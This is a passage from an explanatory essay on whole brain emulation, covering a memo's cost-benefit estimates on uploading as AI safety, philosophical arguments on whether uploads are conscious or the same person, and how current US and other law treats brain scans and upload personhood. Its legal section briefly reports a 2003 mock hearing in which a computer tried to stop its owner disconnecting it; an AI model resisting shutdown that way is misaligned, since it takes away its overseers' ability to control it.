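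Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reassessed the technology in light of recent advances in AI. Schons began his research mainly hoping to reduce the risks from AI. Because AI is advancing so fast, he is now less sure that emulation would help, and he puts more weight on its value for medicine and basic science.

The memo argues against spending heavily on uploading for the sake of AI safety. Its strongest point is that uploads can't supervise the creation of AGI if they arrive after it. Uploads would also be inefficient workers, since the 20,000 chips that one might need could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An upload of a trusted person might not be trustworthy either. Small copying errors could act like a drug, and according to the memo it is quite possible that the upload would be, in effect, drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would wake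 up in circumstances that no human has faced.

The memo's comparison with AI models is less convincing on trust. It says that developers can see inside AI models much better than inside people and will have tested them far more. But the host of an upload could record every simulated neuron, which no one can do with a living brain, and people have thousands of years of experience judging one another. The memo's timing objection doesn't depend on its argument about trust.

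In the remaining case, governments stop AI development before it goes too far and use the pause to build uploads. To estimate what earlier spending would be worth in that case, the memo assumes that uploads would take 12 months to build once AGI exists, and that $100 million spent beforehand would save about 0.3 months. Most of what researchers learned early would be of little use, because AI would soon do the same work better.

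The saving matters only if the pause collapses during those 0.3 months, after the uploads are ready but before they would otherwise have been. If the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, the building time is B months and the saving is Δ months, the probability of this is about:

P = h Δ e^(−hB)

It is highest when h = 1/B, meaning that the average pause lasts exactly as long as the uploads take to build. For a build time of 12 months and a saving of 0.3 months, the maximum is 0.9 percent. The memo uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. It then multiplies this by a 1 percent chance that the world agrees on a pause and that uploads are useful during it, and by a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe if they arrive in time. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

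Most of these numbers are guesses. Someone who thought a pause ten times as likely would calculate a benefit ten times as large. The estimate also leaves out every other reason to want uploads, including longer lives and treatments for brain disease, so it can't show that the research is a bad investment overall.

Another worry, which Nick Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that the research would speed up AI. If engineers worked out how the cortex learns from so few examples, they could use the same method in an AI system long before anyone could upload a person. The result could be a powerful AI that uses some of the brain's methods without having any human values. Supporters of emulation sometimes present faster AI progress as a benefit. The Allen Institute, for instance, says that brain emulation may lead to AI that is more accurate and learns more efficiently.

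So far, the influence seems to run mainly from AI to neuroscience. Amodei mentions a computational mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mouse brains. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

Losing a day is a small harm, but the benefit is also small. On the memo's figures, the same money would bring uploads forward by about nine days. Those nine days matter only in the 1 percent of futures with a pause in which uploads are useful, while the lost day matters in nearly all futures. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing a day would raise the risk by about 27 in a million, nine times as much as the earlier uploads would reduce it. The argument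 for hurrying uploading as a protection against AI is therefore weak even on assumptions that make the danger of speeding up AI very small.

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists uploads among the possible results of very rapid progress in biology. He says they might help humanity transcend its physical limits but carry risks he finds "disquieting". If uploading arrived sooner, there would also be less time to decide who may be copied and who may run the copy.

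Modest spending is easier to defend than a rush. By the memo's figures, spending $10 million reduces risk five times as much per dollar as spending $100 million, and 30 times as much as spending $1 billion. Ten million dollars is enough for a serious attempt to find out whether an emulated fly remembers what the living fly learned, and a negative result would be useful before anyone sells the procedure to people.

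## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be you?

An upload could have all of a person's memories and habits and still feel nothing, or it could be conscious but a new person, with the original dead. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates these worries by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even proof that uploads are conscious would not show that anyone survives uploading.

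An upload is conscious if there is something it is like to be that upload, as there is something it is like to have a headache. For everyone except the person being scanned, whether the upload is conscious matters more than whether it is that person, because a conscious upload can suffer either way.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of this view by imagining a brain whose neurons give way, one at a time, to silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron did. The argument starts by assuming that functionalism is wrong:

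1. Suppose the all-silicon brain is not conscious, although its parts interact just as the neurons did.
2. A series of brains connects the original to the silicon one. Each has one more chip than the last, and all of them behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, consciousness must either vanish in a single step or fade over many.
4. If it vanished in a single step, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a jump like that.
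5. If it faded, some of the people in the series would be rational and conscious but wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
6. Rational beings whose minds are working normally are not that wrong about their own experience.
7. So the silicon brain is conscious after all.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. Chalmers illustrates it with Joe, who is partway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a faint pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a very mild twinge. Some patients with brain damage make mistakes this large, insisting that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

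A companion argument is meant to show that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original, not just some experiences. Suppose a switch moves control between part of someone's brain and a silicon backup. If the neurons produced an experience of red where the silicon produced one of blue, an apple would appear to change colour each time the switch flipped, yet the person staring at it would notice nothing.

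The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biology, then Joe's experience does fade, and his reports show only that the chips work. People who distrust what the all-silicon brain says about itself have much the same reason to distrust Joe, who is part silicon. Chalmers says the argument makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it, which seems right. It makes it harder to deny that silicon could be conscious, but someone willing to accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience can still deny it.

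### The copy's reasons for thinking it is conscious

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses the same replacement story, then adds another argument. He imagines talking to a detailed digital copy of himself. The copy says that it is conscious, and keeps saying so after he proves to it that it is running on a computer. It has all the facts he has and reasons exactly as he does. He asks what rational basis he could have for rejecting the copy's conclusion if the same reasoning convinces him that he is conscious.

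Robert Long, who writes about the possible consciousness of AI systems, calls this the "parity of reasoning" argument. In *Digital people*, he thinks it succeeds where the replacement argument fails. A chip that did everything a neuron does inside living tissue may be impossible to build. A simulation doesn't have to fit into living tissue, so programmers can include blood flow, drifting chemicals and anything else that turns out to matter. But it is hard to see what series of small steps would lead from a brain to a simulation like that, so Joe's case can't show that the simulation is conscious. Long instead appeals directly to the match between the brain and the simulation.

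The parity argument has a gap, though. A person may know they are conscious from having experiences, not from reasoning. If the copy had no experiences, it would go through the same steps but start from the false premise that it had them. Karnofsky would reply that whatever makes people say they are conscious is a pattern of information processing, and that the copy has the same pattern. This is a good reason to take the copy seriously, but it assumes that experience comes with the pattern, which his opponents deny.

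### Searle and the simulated rainstorm

The philosopher John Searle argued for decades that a computer running a program only simulates a mind, just as a computer can simulate a rainstorm without anything inside it getting wet. He also imagined what you might experience as silicon gradually replaced your brain. You go blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting that you see a red object.

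Chalmers replies that Searle's patient could not form the thought "I'm going blind". The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, so no process in the brain could correspond to the new belief or the accompanying horror. He answers the rainstorm comparison by pointing out that some things survive simulation. Although a simulated storm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organization. We therefore can't draw a conclusion about uploads from the rainstorm until we know whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing.

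### What living cells do that chips do not

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, accepts in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) that what a system does is what counts, but denies that chips would do what neurons do. Small molecules such as nitric oxide drift between neurons, blood vessels and glia. A neuron's own activity also changes it, so it responds differently the second time it receives the same stimulus, whereas engineers design chips not to change with use. On his view, the person would behave more and more differently as chips replaced the neurons, at least in fine details such as timing, so Joe, who behaves exactly as before, could not exist.

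Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so a chip need only respond within the range of ways the neuron itself might have responded. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, counters that this compares single responses, while the real differences accumulate. Part of this dispute is about engineering, because an emulation would meet much of the objection if its synapses changed by accurate rules and it stayed within the person's natural variation for years.

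Besides the spikes that pass from cell to cell, a brain has slower electrical waves that spread across large regions as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, suspects that these waves matter to experience. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. A fast rhythm in the fly's brain synchronized with the flicker of whichever object the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers made the smaller one rewarding, both the attention and the rhythm shifted to it. A computer can calculate these waves without producing them, so he thinks a conscious machine would need new hardware with something resembling cell membranes.

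The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The fly researchers found that shifting the animal's attention changed the rhythm, but they did not test whether changing the rhythm would shift its attention. Many neuroscientists regard the waves as a by-product. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights, which might disturb the waves, have no obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes this is a good question.

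In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) distinguishes two claims that biological critics tend to blur: that computers will never match the abilities of a conscious animal, and that they might match them all and still feel nothing. A working upload would largely refute the first claim, since it would talk, plan and learn as the person did. Critics would then have to defend the second, which Schwitzgebel thinks awkwardly implies that consciousness does nothing psychologically important, because a being could do everything psychologically important without it. He also argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved from many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only ours could support consciousness. Critics who accept this must explain why alien chemistry could support consciousness but chips could not. He does not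 rule out either claim.

### Integrated information theory

Godfrey-Smith could reply that an upload and a brain do not do the same things, since the electrical activity in the chips is nothing like a brain's. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, generalizes this idea. It holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical network of causes and effects, not on the program it runs. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the system's parts work as a single whole that can't be divided without losing something. A brain contains a large whole with high Φ.

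Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. Each circuit in the computer connects directly to only a few others, so they suspect that the physical machine would break down into many tiny units of low Φ. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), this would be true even if the program simulated a human brain flawlessly. But the theory does not require biology, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a physical structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. A supporter could therefore accept that consciousness would survive if chips wired together replaced the neurons, but deny that it would survive a move to a data centre.

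Nobody could check whether the theory is right about the two machines. The silicon brain and the data centre could run the same model and describe their experiences in the same words. Researchers test theories of consciousness largely by asking people what they experience, but under this theory they would have to believe one machine's reports and ignore the other's. The theory also implies, as Godfrey-Smith notes, that simple switching devices are slightly conscious. That doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to want strong evidence before using the theory to dismiss an upload's apparent pain.

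### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth believes that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) argues that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* concludes that a perfect silicon substitute for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism. He adds that an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, while a living brain has to keep working continuously to stay alive.

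Seth's arguments weaken the replacement story more than the case for uploading. An emulation could include the extra spikes and their effects on other cells without any waste to clear. Seth could fairly reply that this simulates the process without making anything conscious, unless computation is enough for consciousness, but whether it is enough remains an open question. Kleiner adds, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth and his allies also disagree about which biology matters. Seth relies heavily on predictive processing, the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports Seth's general approach but calls this part of it "probably a wrong turn".

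Chalmers's best point may be that nobody can explain how neurons produce feelings or how silicon could, so the mystery alone gives no reason to favour neurons. An emulation that copies how the brain's parts affect one another seems a serious candidate for consciousness, and probably a better one than any other kind of software. The doubts are mostly about conventional computers. Godfrey-Smith, Tononi and Koch all allow that a suitably brain-like machine might be conscious, so the choice of hardware could affect whether an upload is conscious, as well as its speed and cost.

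### Who survives in each case

Suppose from here on that uploads are conscious. Whether you would survive as one depends on what makes you the same person from one year to the next. On the bodily view, your living brain or body has to continue. On the psychological view, you survive if your memories, intentions and character continue, with later states developing from earlier ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about this psychological connection rather than identity, and that a person could have it to two successors at once.

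| | The scan destroys the brain | The original survives the scan | Chips gradually replace the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily view | You die, and the upload is someone new | You are the biological person | You are gone by the end, though it is hard to say when |
| Psychological view | You survive as the upload | Two people have a claim to be you | You survive |
| Parfit's view | What matters continues in the upload | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |

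The middle column causes the most trouble. Chalmers imagines that Dave has a harmless scan, which leaves a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. Suppose BioDave catches a cold the next day. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, and that person would both have a cold and not have one. So they can't both be Dave. Most people would pick BioDave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. This is the strongest argument that a destructive scan kills the person scanned.

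Some philosophers say that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. BioDave is the closest if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave is. On this view, your survival depends on events that have nothing to do with you. Suppose a host starts one upload from a destructive scan of Dave, and Dave survives as that upload. If a technician on another continent starts a second, identical upload at the same moment, neither is closest, and it seems that Dave is dead, even though the first upload is exactly the same in both cases.

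Another view is that a person is a pattern, so each upload is Dave in the way that each copy of a novel is the same novel. No copy then has to be singled out as the real Dave. But although a novel is unharmed when one copy burns, an upload in pain gets no relief from knowing that another copy is comfortable.

The most convincing answer is that a person can branch. Philosophers first discussed this with an imaginary operation that puts the two halves of a brain into different bodies, where each half works well and remembers the same past. It seems wrong to call the operation fatal, since either half alone would have been enough for survival. On Parfit's view, the patient is identical to neither resulting person but has what matters in survival twice over. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply available to optimists about uploading. Karnofsky's worker ordered a temporary copy of himself and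 woke up in a hotel room as that copy. If people can branch, he should care beforehand as much about what will happen in the hotel room as about what will happen at home. If the bodily view is right, he will never see the hotel, and a new person will wake there falsely believing that he ordered the copy.

### Gradual replacement and the speed of the change

The optimists' best argument comes from the right-hand column. Suppose 1 percent of Dave's brain is replaced with silicon each month for 100 months, and write Dave_n for the person after n months. If Dave_(n+1) is always the same person as Dave_n, then Dave_100 is Dave. A critic who denies that Dave_100 is Dave must say that one of the monthly replacements killed him. This is harder to believe when the steps are smaller, and if neurons are replaced one at a time, the critic must say that replacing a single neuron killed him.

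The critic can say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually ceases to exist. Chalmers objects that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this kills us. The comparison is not exact, because only ordinary turnover leaves a living brain. A defender of the bodily view can therefore consistently accept that we survive ordinary turnover and deny that Dave survives replacement by chips.

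If Dave survives 100 months of replacement, he should presumably survive 100 hours, or 100 seconds. In the limit, all the neurons are replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. A pessimist can reply that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship stays the same ship if sailors replace its planks one by one, but not if they burn it and build a replica. Chalmers considers this the pessimists' best reply, though he doubts that ships are a good guide to people. We can more or less decide whether to call it the same ship, but it seems there must be a real answer about whether somebody died.

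He is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he calls it the safest method. It is also by far the furthest from being achieved, because it would need tiny devices that could learn each neuron's behaviour and take the neuron's place in a living brain.

Philosophers disagree about these cases roughly as the theories predict. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent towards the view that the person dies. The split was 67 to 22 among supporters of a psychological view and 12 to 70 among supporters of a biological view. Supporters of a biological view should find survival even less plausible for uploading, because the teleporter's duplicate at least has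 a living brain.

### What an upload's own word is worth

The obvious way to find out whether an upload is conscious is to ask it. The answer would carry surprisingly little weight. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis by this rule:

odds after = odds before × P(report | conscious) / P(report | not conscious)

An accurate emulation of someone who believes they are conscious will almost certainly say "I am conscious" whether or not it is, so the statement doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. Chalmers similarly writes that there would be no point in performing his switching experiment, because we already know that the subject would report no change.

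Complaints from an upload would be more informative than a lack of complaints, because a copy with no experience at all would not complain either. If an upload said that colours looked washed out or that music no longer moved it, and the person had never said such things, something in the copy would be wrong. The engineers could not be sure whether the upload's experience had faded or only its judgement of that experience had changed, but they would have good reason to stop and investigate.

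How much an upload's words count as evidence also depends on what produces them. The diary-trained language model described earlier may write "I'm in pain" because the diarist often did. An emulation's words are harder to dismiss, because they have the same kind of causes as the person's own. A distilled upload's words fall in between. Any upload's testimony is worthless if the host has edited the program to make it sound content, so outsiders would need to know what the host had changed.

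If an upload remembers where the person hid a key, and nobody involved in building it knew, this is good evidence that the memory survived. But the upload can't show that the person survived. DigiDave would say "I went to sleep in the clinic and woke up here" even with BioDave standing next to him, and so would each of ten copies. Supporters of the bodily view can accept that the memory of the key is real and still hold that the upload is someone new.

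Chalmers expects the argument to fade in practice. He thinks that once people have friends with partly silicon brains who behave as they always did, few will seriously believe that those friends are unconscious or dead. He is probably right about what people will believe, but they would believe it even if their friends were in fact unconscious or dead, so an eventual consensus would add little to the arguments.

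### Whether to have the scan

On the bodily view, a destructive scan kills the person. It might still be worth having at the end of life, because it could leave behind a "digital descendant", a phrase used by Catherine Liang, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Some people will feel that even a perfect copy of their brain leaves out part of who they are. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the same institute, said, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

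On the psychological view, whether you survive depends on the quality of the copy. A scan that lost most of someone's memories would lose most of the person. Anyone who also thinks that branching ends survival would want a contract that allows only one copy to run. On Parfit's view, a second copy is no threat, and a man who dies a week after a harmless scan loses about as much as someone who forgets a week. On the bodily view, he dies even if the upload keeps running.

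Most people will be unsure whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be them, and these doubts compound. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an upload would be conscious, a 50 percent chance that a conscious upload would be her, and a 50 percent chance that the technology would work. Her chance of surviving is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. She would be foolish to accept a destructive scan if she had 30 years left to live, but she might reasonably accept one if she had a week left and the life on offer seemed worth having. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive a destructive upload, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one. Karnofsky's answer to whether a digital copy of him would be him is "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much." That attitude is sensible for someone predicting how digital people would change the world, but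 less helpful to a patient deciding whether to be uploaded.

By her figures, there is also a 15 percent chance that the scan produces a conscious person who is not her. That person would remember signing the form and would have to live with whatever host she had chosen.

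## What current law would make of a scanned brain and a running upload

No legislature seems to have passed a law about uploads, so courts would have to use rules written for corpses, medical records, software and wills. Suppose Ruth, a 70-year-old Californian with terminal cancer, pays a company to preserve and scan her brain, then run the upload in a Utah data centre. Under current law, Ruth would be legally dead, her family would inherit her house, the company would control the scan, and the upload would probably count as the company's software.

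### The scan

California would not let the company start while Ruth was alive. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour, asked its courts for the right to have his body frozen before the tumour destroyed his brain, and for protection from prosecution for Carlos Mondragon, who was going to help him. In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), the California Court of Appeal expressed sympathy but refused. Patients may turn down treatment even if they will die without it, but Donaldson had no treatment to stop. Instead, the court said, "a third person will simply kill" him. Donaldson also failed to get an order keeping the coroner away from his remains, so an autopsy could still have ruined his brain. His doctors had expected him to die by August 1993, but he lived until 2006.

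*Premortem Cryopreservation Does Not Cause Death* (2017), a blog post, questions why the courts treated this as assisted suicide when the aim was to wake up later. California counts people as dead after "irreversible cessation" of either their circulation and breathing or all brain function, so someone doctors could revive might not be legally dead. However, Donaldson accepted in his own complaint that he would meet the definition. The argument is even weaker for Ruth, because nobody plans to revive her sliced brain. The legal test concerns her heart, lungs and brain, so a court could find that she had died without deciding whether the upload was her.

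California has allowed assisted dying since 2016. Doctors can prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who is expected to die within six months, but the patient must take it without help. The law expressly rules out lethal injection, so Ruth's team could wait at her bedside but could not use the fixative to end her life. Canada's law is worded more loosely. It lets a clinician administer "a substance" that causes death at the patient's request, and that could in theory include a fixative. But the clinician must also follow provincial and professional standards, and an experimental brain preservation would be hard to fit within them.

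Nectome allows 12 minutes between the heart stopping and the washout of the blood, and waiting to declare death uses up some of that time. When hospitals recover organs after a patient's heart stops, they usually wait two to five minutes before declaring death, in case the heart restarts. The same wait would leave Ruth's team seven to ten minutes. Starting so soon also creates a legal risk, because if the first fluid carried enough oxygen to restore some brain function, a prosecutor could argue that Ruth was still alive and that the fixative killed her. Doctors already disagree about a similar issue, restarting circulation in organ donors.

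The law allows much more once Ruth is legally dead. California's version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law for US states, lets her donate her body for research, and her family can't overrule her. An appeal court upheld an order against state officials who had tried to interfere with bodies left to the cryonics organization Alcor, because there was no evidence that Alcor endangered public health. In England, the High Court ruled in 2016 that the mother of a dying 14-year-old could arrange the girl's cryopreservation. The judge stressed that he was settling a dispute between her parents, not approving cryonics.

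A gift of Ruth's brain for research would cover slicing and imaging it, but it is much less clear whether the gift would cover running the resulting upload. US federal research rules protect "living" individuals, so scanning a dead person's brain doesn't count as research on a human subject. An ethics committee would have had to approve a trial of a new painkiller on Ruth while she was alive, but it might have no power over the first attempt to run her upload, even though the upload could be in pain.

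### The stored data

The leading California case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), suggests that Ruth's scan doesn't belong to her estate. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. Without telling him, his doctor and a researcher then developed a valuable cell line from his tissue, which the university patented. The state's Supreme Court rejected Moore's claim that they had taken his property, partly because it feared that such claims would hold back research. But it let him sue his doctor for hiding a financial interest when asking for his consent.

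A scan is even further removed from the body than a cell line, so the estate would have a better chance with a claim about consent. For example, it could sue if the company had concealed a plan to sell copies. Moore had compared his cells to his name or face, which others can't freely exploit, and the court replied that the useful proteins his cells made were the same in everyone. That reasoning might still help Ruth, because her wiring is unique to her and so more like a face than a protein.

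The company may not own the scan either. US copyright does not protect facts, however much work it took to collect them, and the wiring of Ruth's brain is a fact. The European Union separately protects investment in a database for 15 years. Elsewhere the company would rely on trade secrecy, its contract with Ruth and its ownership of the drives. Physical control would matter most, because the estate would have to go to court to stop the company from using the data.

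Privacy law offers less protection than one might expect, because lawmakers were mostly thinking of headsets and implants that record living brains.

| Rule | What it protects | Would it cover a scan of Ruth's preserved brain? |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act, as amended in 2024 | Data from measuring the activity of a consumer's nervous system | Probably not as neural data, because the scan records structure |
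| Colorado's privacy act, as amended in 2024 | Biological data, including neural data, used to identify someone | Probably not, unless the company used it for identification |
| Chile's constitution, as amended in 2021 | Brain activity and information that comes from it | Unclear |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data of living people | No, although member states can protect the dead |
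| UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology | Data on the structure, activity and function of the nervous system | It fits the definition, but the recommendation is not binding |

The word "activity" in California's law could exclude a connectome, even though a connectome may reveal more about a person than any headset recording. UNESCO's wording covers connectomes better because it includes structure. Death is a second obstacle, because the state privacy acts give rights to consumers and don't clearly cover dead ones. US medical privacy rules protect records for 50 years after death, but they bind only healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and a brain preservation company might be none of these.

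Chile's Supreme Court has enforced such rules for a living person. In 2023 it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a headset. Ruth's upload would have trouble bringing a similar case. The company running it could record every simulated spike and, because these laws protect natural persons, argue that the recordings were ordinary server logs. Ruth's children might have a better claim if the company also read her genome or decoded her memories, because it would then learn things about living people.

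### Software on someone else's computer

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) describes the two kinds of person that the law recognizes. Natural persons are human beings with inalienable rights. Juristic persons, such as companies, have some of the same rights for practical reasons. Historians traditionally trace juristic persons to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul. Ruth's upload is not a living human body, and nobody has registered it as a company, so unless a court or legislature decided otherwise, the law would treat it as a program on a company's machines.

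This would complicate even simple transactions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and most other states have adopted, a computer program can make a binding contract for whoever is using it, even if no human reviewed the deal. If Ruth's upload ordered a book, the company might have to pay for it. If the upload tried to hire a lawyer to sue the company, the lawyer would have to identify a client that the law recognizes.

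At a 2003 International Bar Association conference, lawyers held a mock hearing on a similar dispute, in which a computer tried to stop its owner from disconnecting it. The audience, acting as the jury, sided with the computer, but the lawyer playing the judge set the verdict aside and left the question to legislatures. Real courts have taken much the same position on animals. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat an elephant named Happy as a person who could challenge her confinement in a zoo.

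Unlike Happy, Ruth's upload could claim to be a human who was already a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre argue against AI personhood on the grounds that personhood requires a unified, lasting consciousness that belongs to one particular self, which they say current AI probably lacks. A faithful upload of one person is a much stronger candidate. But Hoel and Aguirre also want natural persons to control all AI systems, and if that rule included uploads, the company would have more power over Ruth's upload.

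### Laws that say AI is not a person

Some states have tried to settle the matter in advance by denying legal personhood to nonhuman entities. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. The law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. She does not seem to have had uploads in mind, but courts start with the words of a statute, and several of these laws could easily include uploads.

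| State | Status in late 2026 | Who or what it excludes | Would it catch an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | AI and inanimate objects | Probably |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | AI, from the general definition of "person" | Probably, but only as a default |
| Utah | In force since 2024 | AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | Probably |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | AI, software, hardware and any machine | Almost certainly |
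| Ohio | Bill in a House committee | Any software that simulates humanlike thinking | Almost certainly, if enacted |
| Oklahoma | Stalled in the Senate in 2026 | AI | Depends on the wording of any new bill |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | AI | Depends on the final wording |

Under Idaho's *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2022), artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Ruth's lawyer could argue that her upload's intelligence is a copy of a natural one, and that the upload is not asking the state to grant anything because Ruth was already a person. Both arguments would be hard to win. Engineers built the upload, so it is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and the law's clause protecting existing legal persons mentions only organizations such as companies and cities.

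Utah's *Legal Personhood* (Utah Code, 2024) closes one of these gaps. It forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or "recognize" personhood for AI, so Ruth's upload could not avoid the ban by claiming to have been a person all along. The law defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* but doesn't define AI. Its list of things barred from personhood ends with "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". That category was presumably meant as a catch-all, but it wouldn't cover an upload, because taxonomic domains classify organisms and software is not an organism. The state would therefore have to show that the upload was AI or an inanimate object, and it would probably succeed.

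The Tennessee law leaves much less room for argument. According to FastDemocracy's page on *HB 849* (2025), the state's code no longer counts AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine as a "person". The original bill also defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. The law firm Orrick lists the enacted law as excluding AI from "natural person" and "human being" too, although the official summary mentions only "person". The difference hardly matters here, because an upload is a software program on any reading.

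Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computation. A court would be unlikely to exempt an upload because engineers call it an emulation rather than a simulation. The bill would declare Ruth's upload nonsentient for all legal purposes. The upload could not marry, manage a company or own property, and anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, usually the host. The Ohio House of Representatives lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the session ends at the end of the year.

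The bill's sponsor mainly wants to stop people from blaming machines for harm they caused themselves. But he also told News From The States that even a well-developed synthetic intelligence differs fundamentally from humans, who he said are made in God's image. That suggests he would want the law to cover uploads too. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky bill would likewise prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Concern about shifting blame doesn't fit uploads well, because an upload could be to blame for what it did, as any person could.

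Counts of these laws vary because the laws differ in strength. Hoel and Aguirre say at least four states prohibit AI personhood. Liebman points out that North Dakota's law, unlike Idaho's and Utah's, only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes. The original North Dakota bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, but legislators amended it. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 but, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), got no further. Its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas on AI.

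A later legislature can repeal these laws, and a state cannot take away rights that the US Constitution gives to "any person", a phrase that courts have long applied to companies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which also brought Happy's case, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional on its face. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article objects that none of the state laws or bills expires or requires a scientific review, and proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. A ten-year limit would be especially useful for uploads, since the first may arrive decades after the laws that decide their status.

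A state that denies uploads legal personhood may still be able to protect them. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so giving an upload even one right could breach Utah's ban. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of many rights and duties, and having one or two of them is not enough to make something a person. Utah's practice fits the bundle theory better, because the state denies personhood to animals but still punishes cruelty to them. Utah could presumably criminalize torturing an upload without changing its personhood law.

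### The estate

Under inheritance law, Ruth's death is an ordinary death. Her executor pays her debts from what she owned, and the rest goes to whoever is named in her will. Her marriage and job end, but many other contracts, such as her mortgage, bind her estate. The first column below shows what would happen under current law, and the other two show what could change if a legislature recognized the upload as a person.

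| | The upload is software | The upload is a new person | The upload is still Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and savings | Go to the heirs | Go to the heirs, unless the will names the upload | Stay with the upload |
| Marriage | Ends | Ends, but the upload may marry | Continues |
| Debts | Estate pays | Estate pays | Upload owes them |
| Job | Ends | Ends, but the upload may take a new one | Could continue |
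| Life insurance | Pays out | Pays out | Does not pay out |

The last column would be the hardest to manage, mainly because of the delay between death and the upload's first run. If Ruth's upload first runs 20 years after her death, her husband may have remarried and her children may have sold the house. If the upload had been Ruth all along, the second marriage would be bigamous and the buyers would be living in her home.

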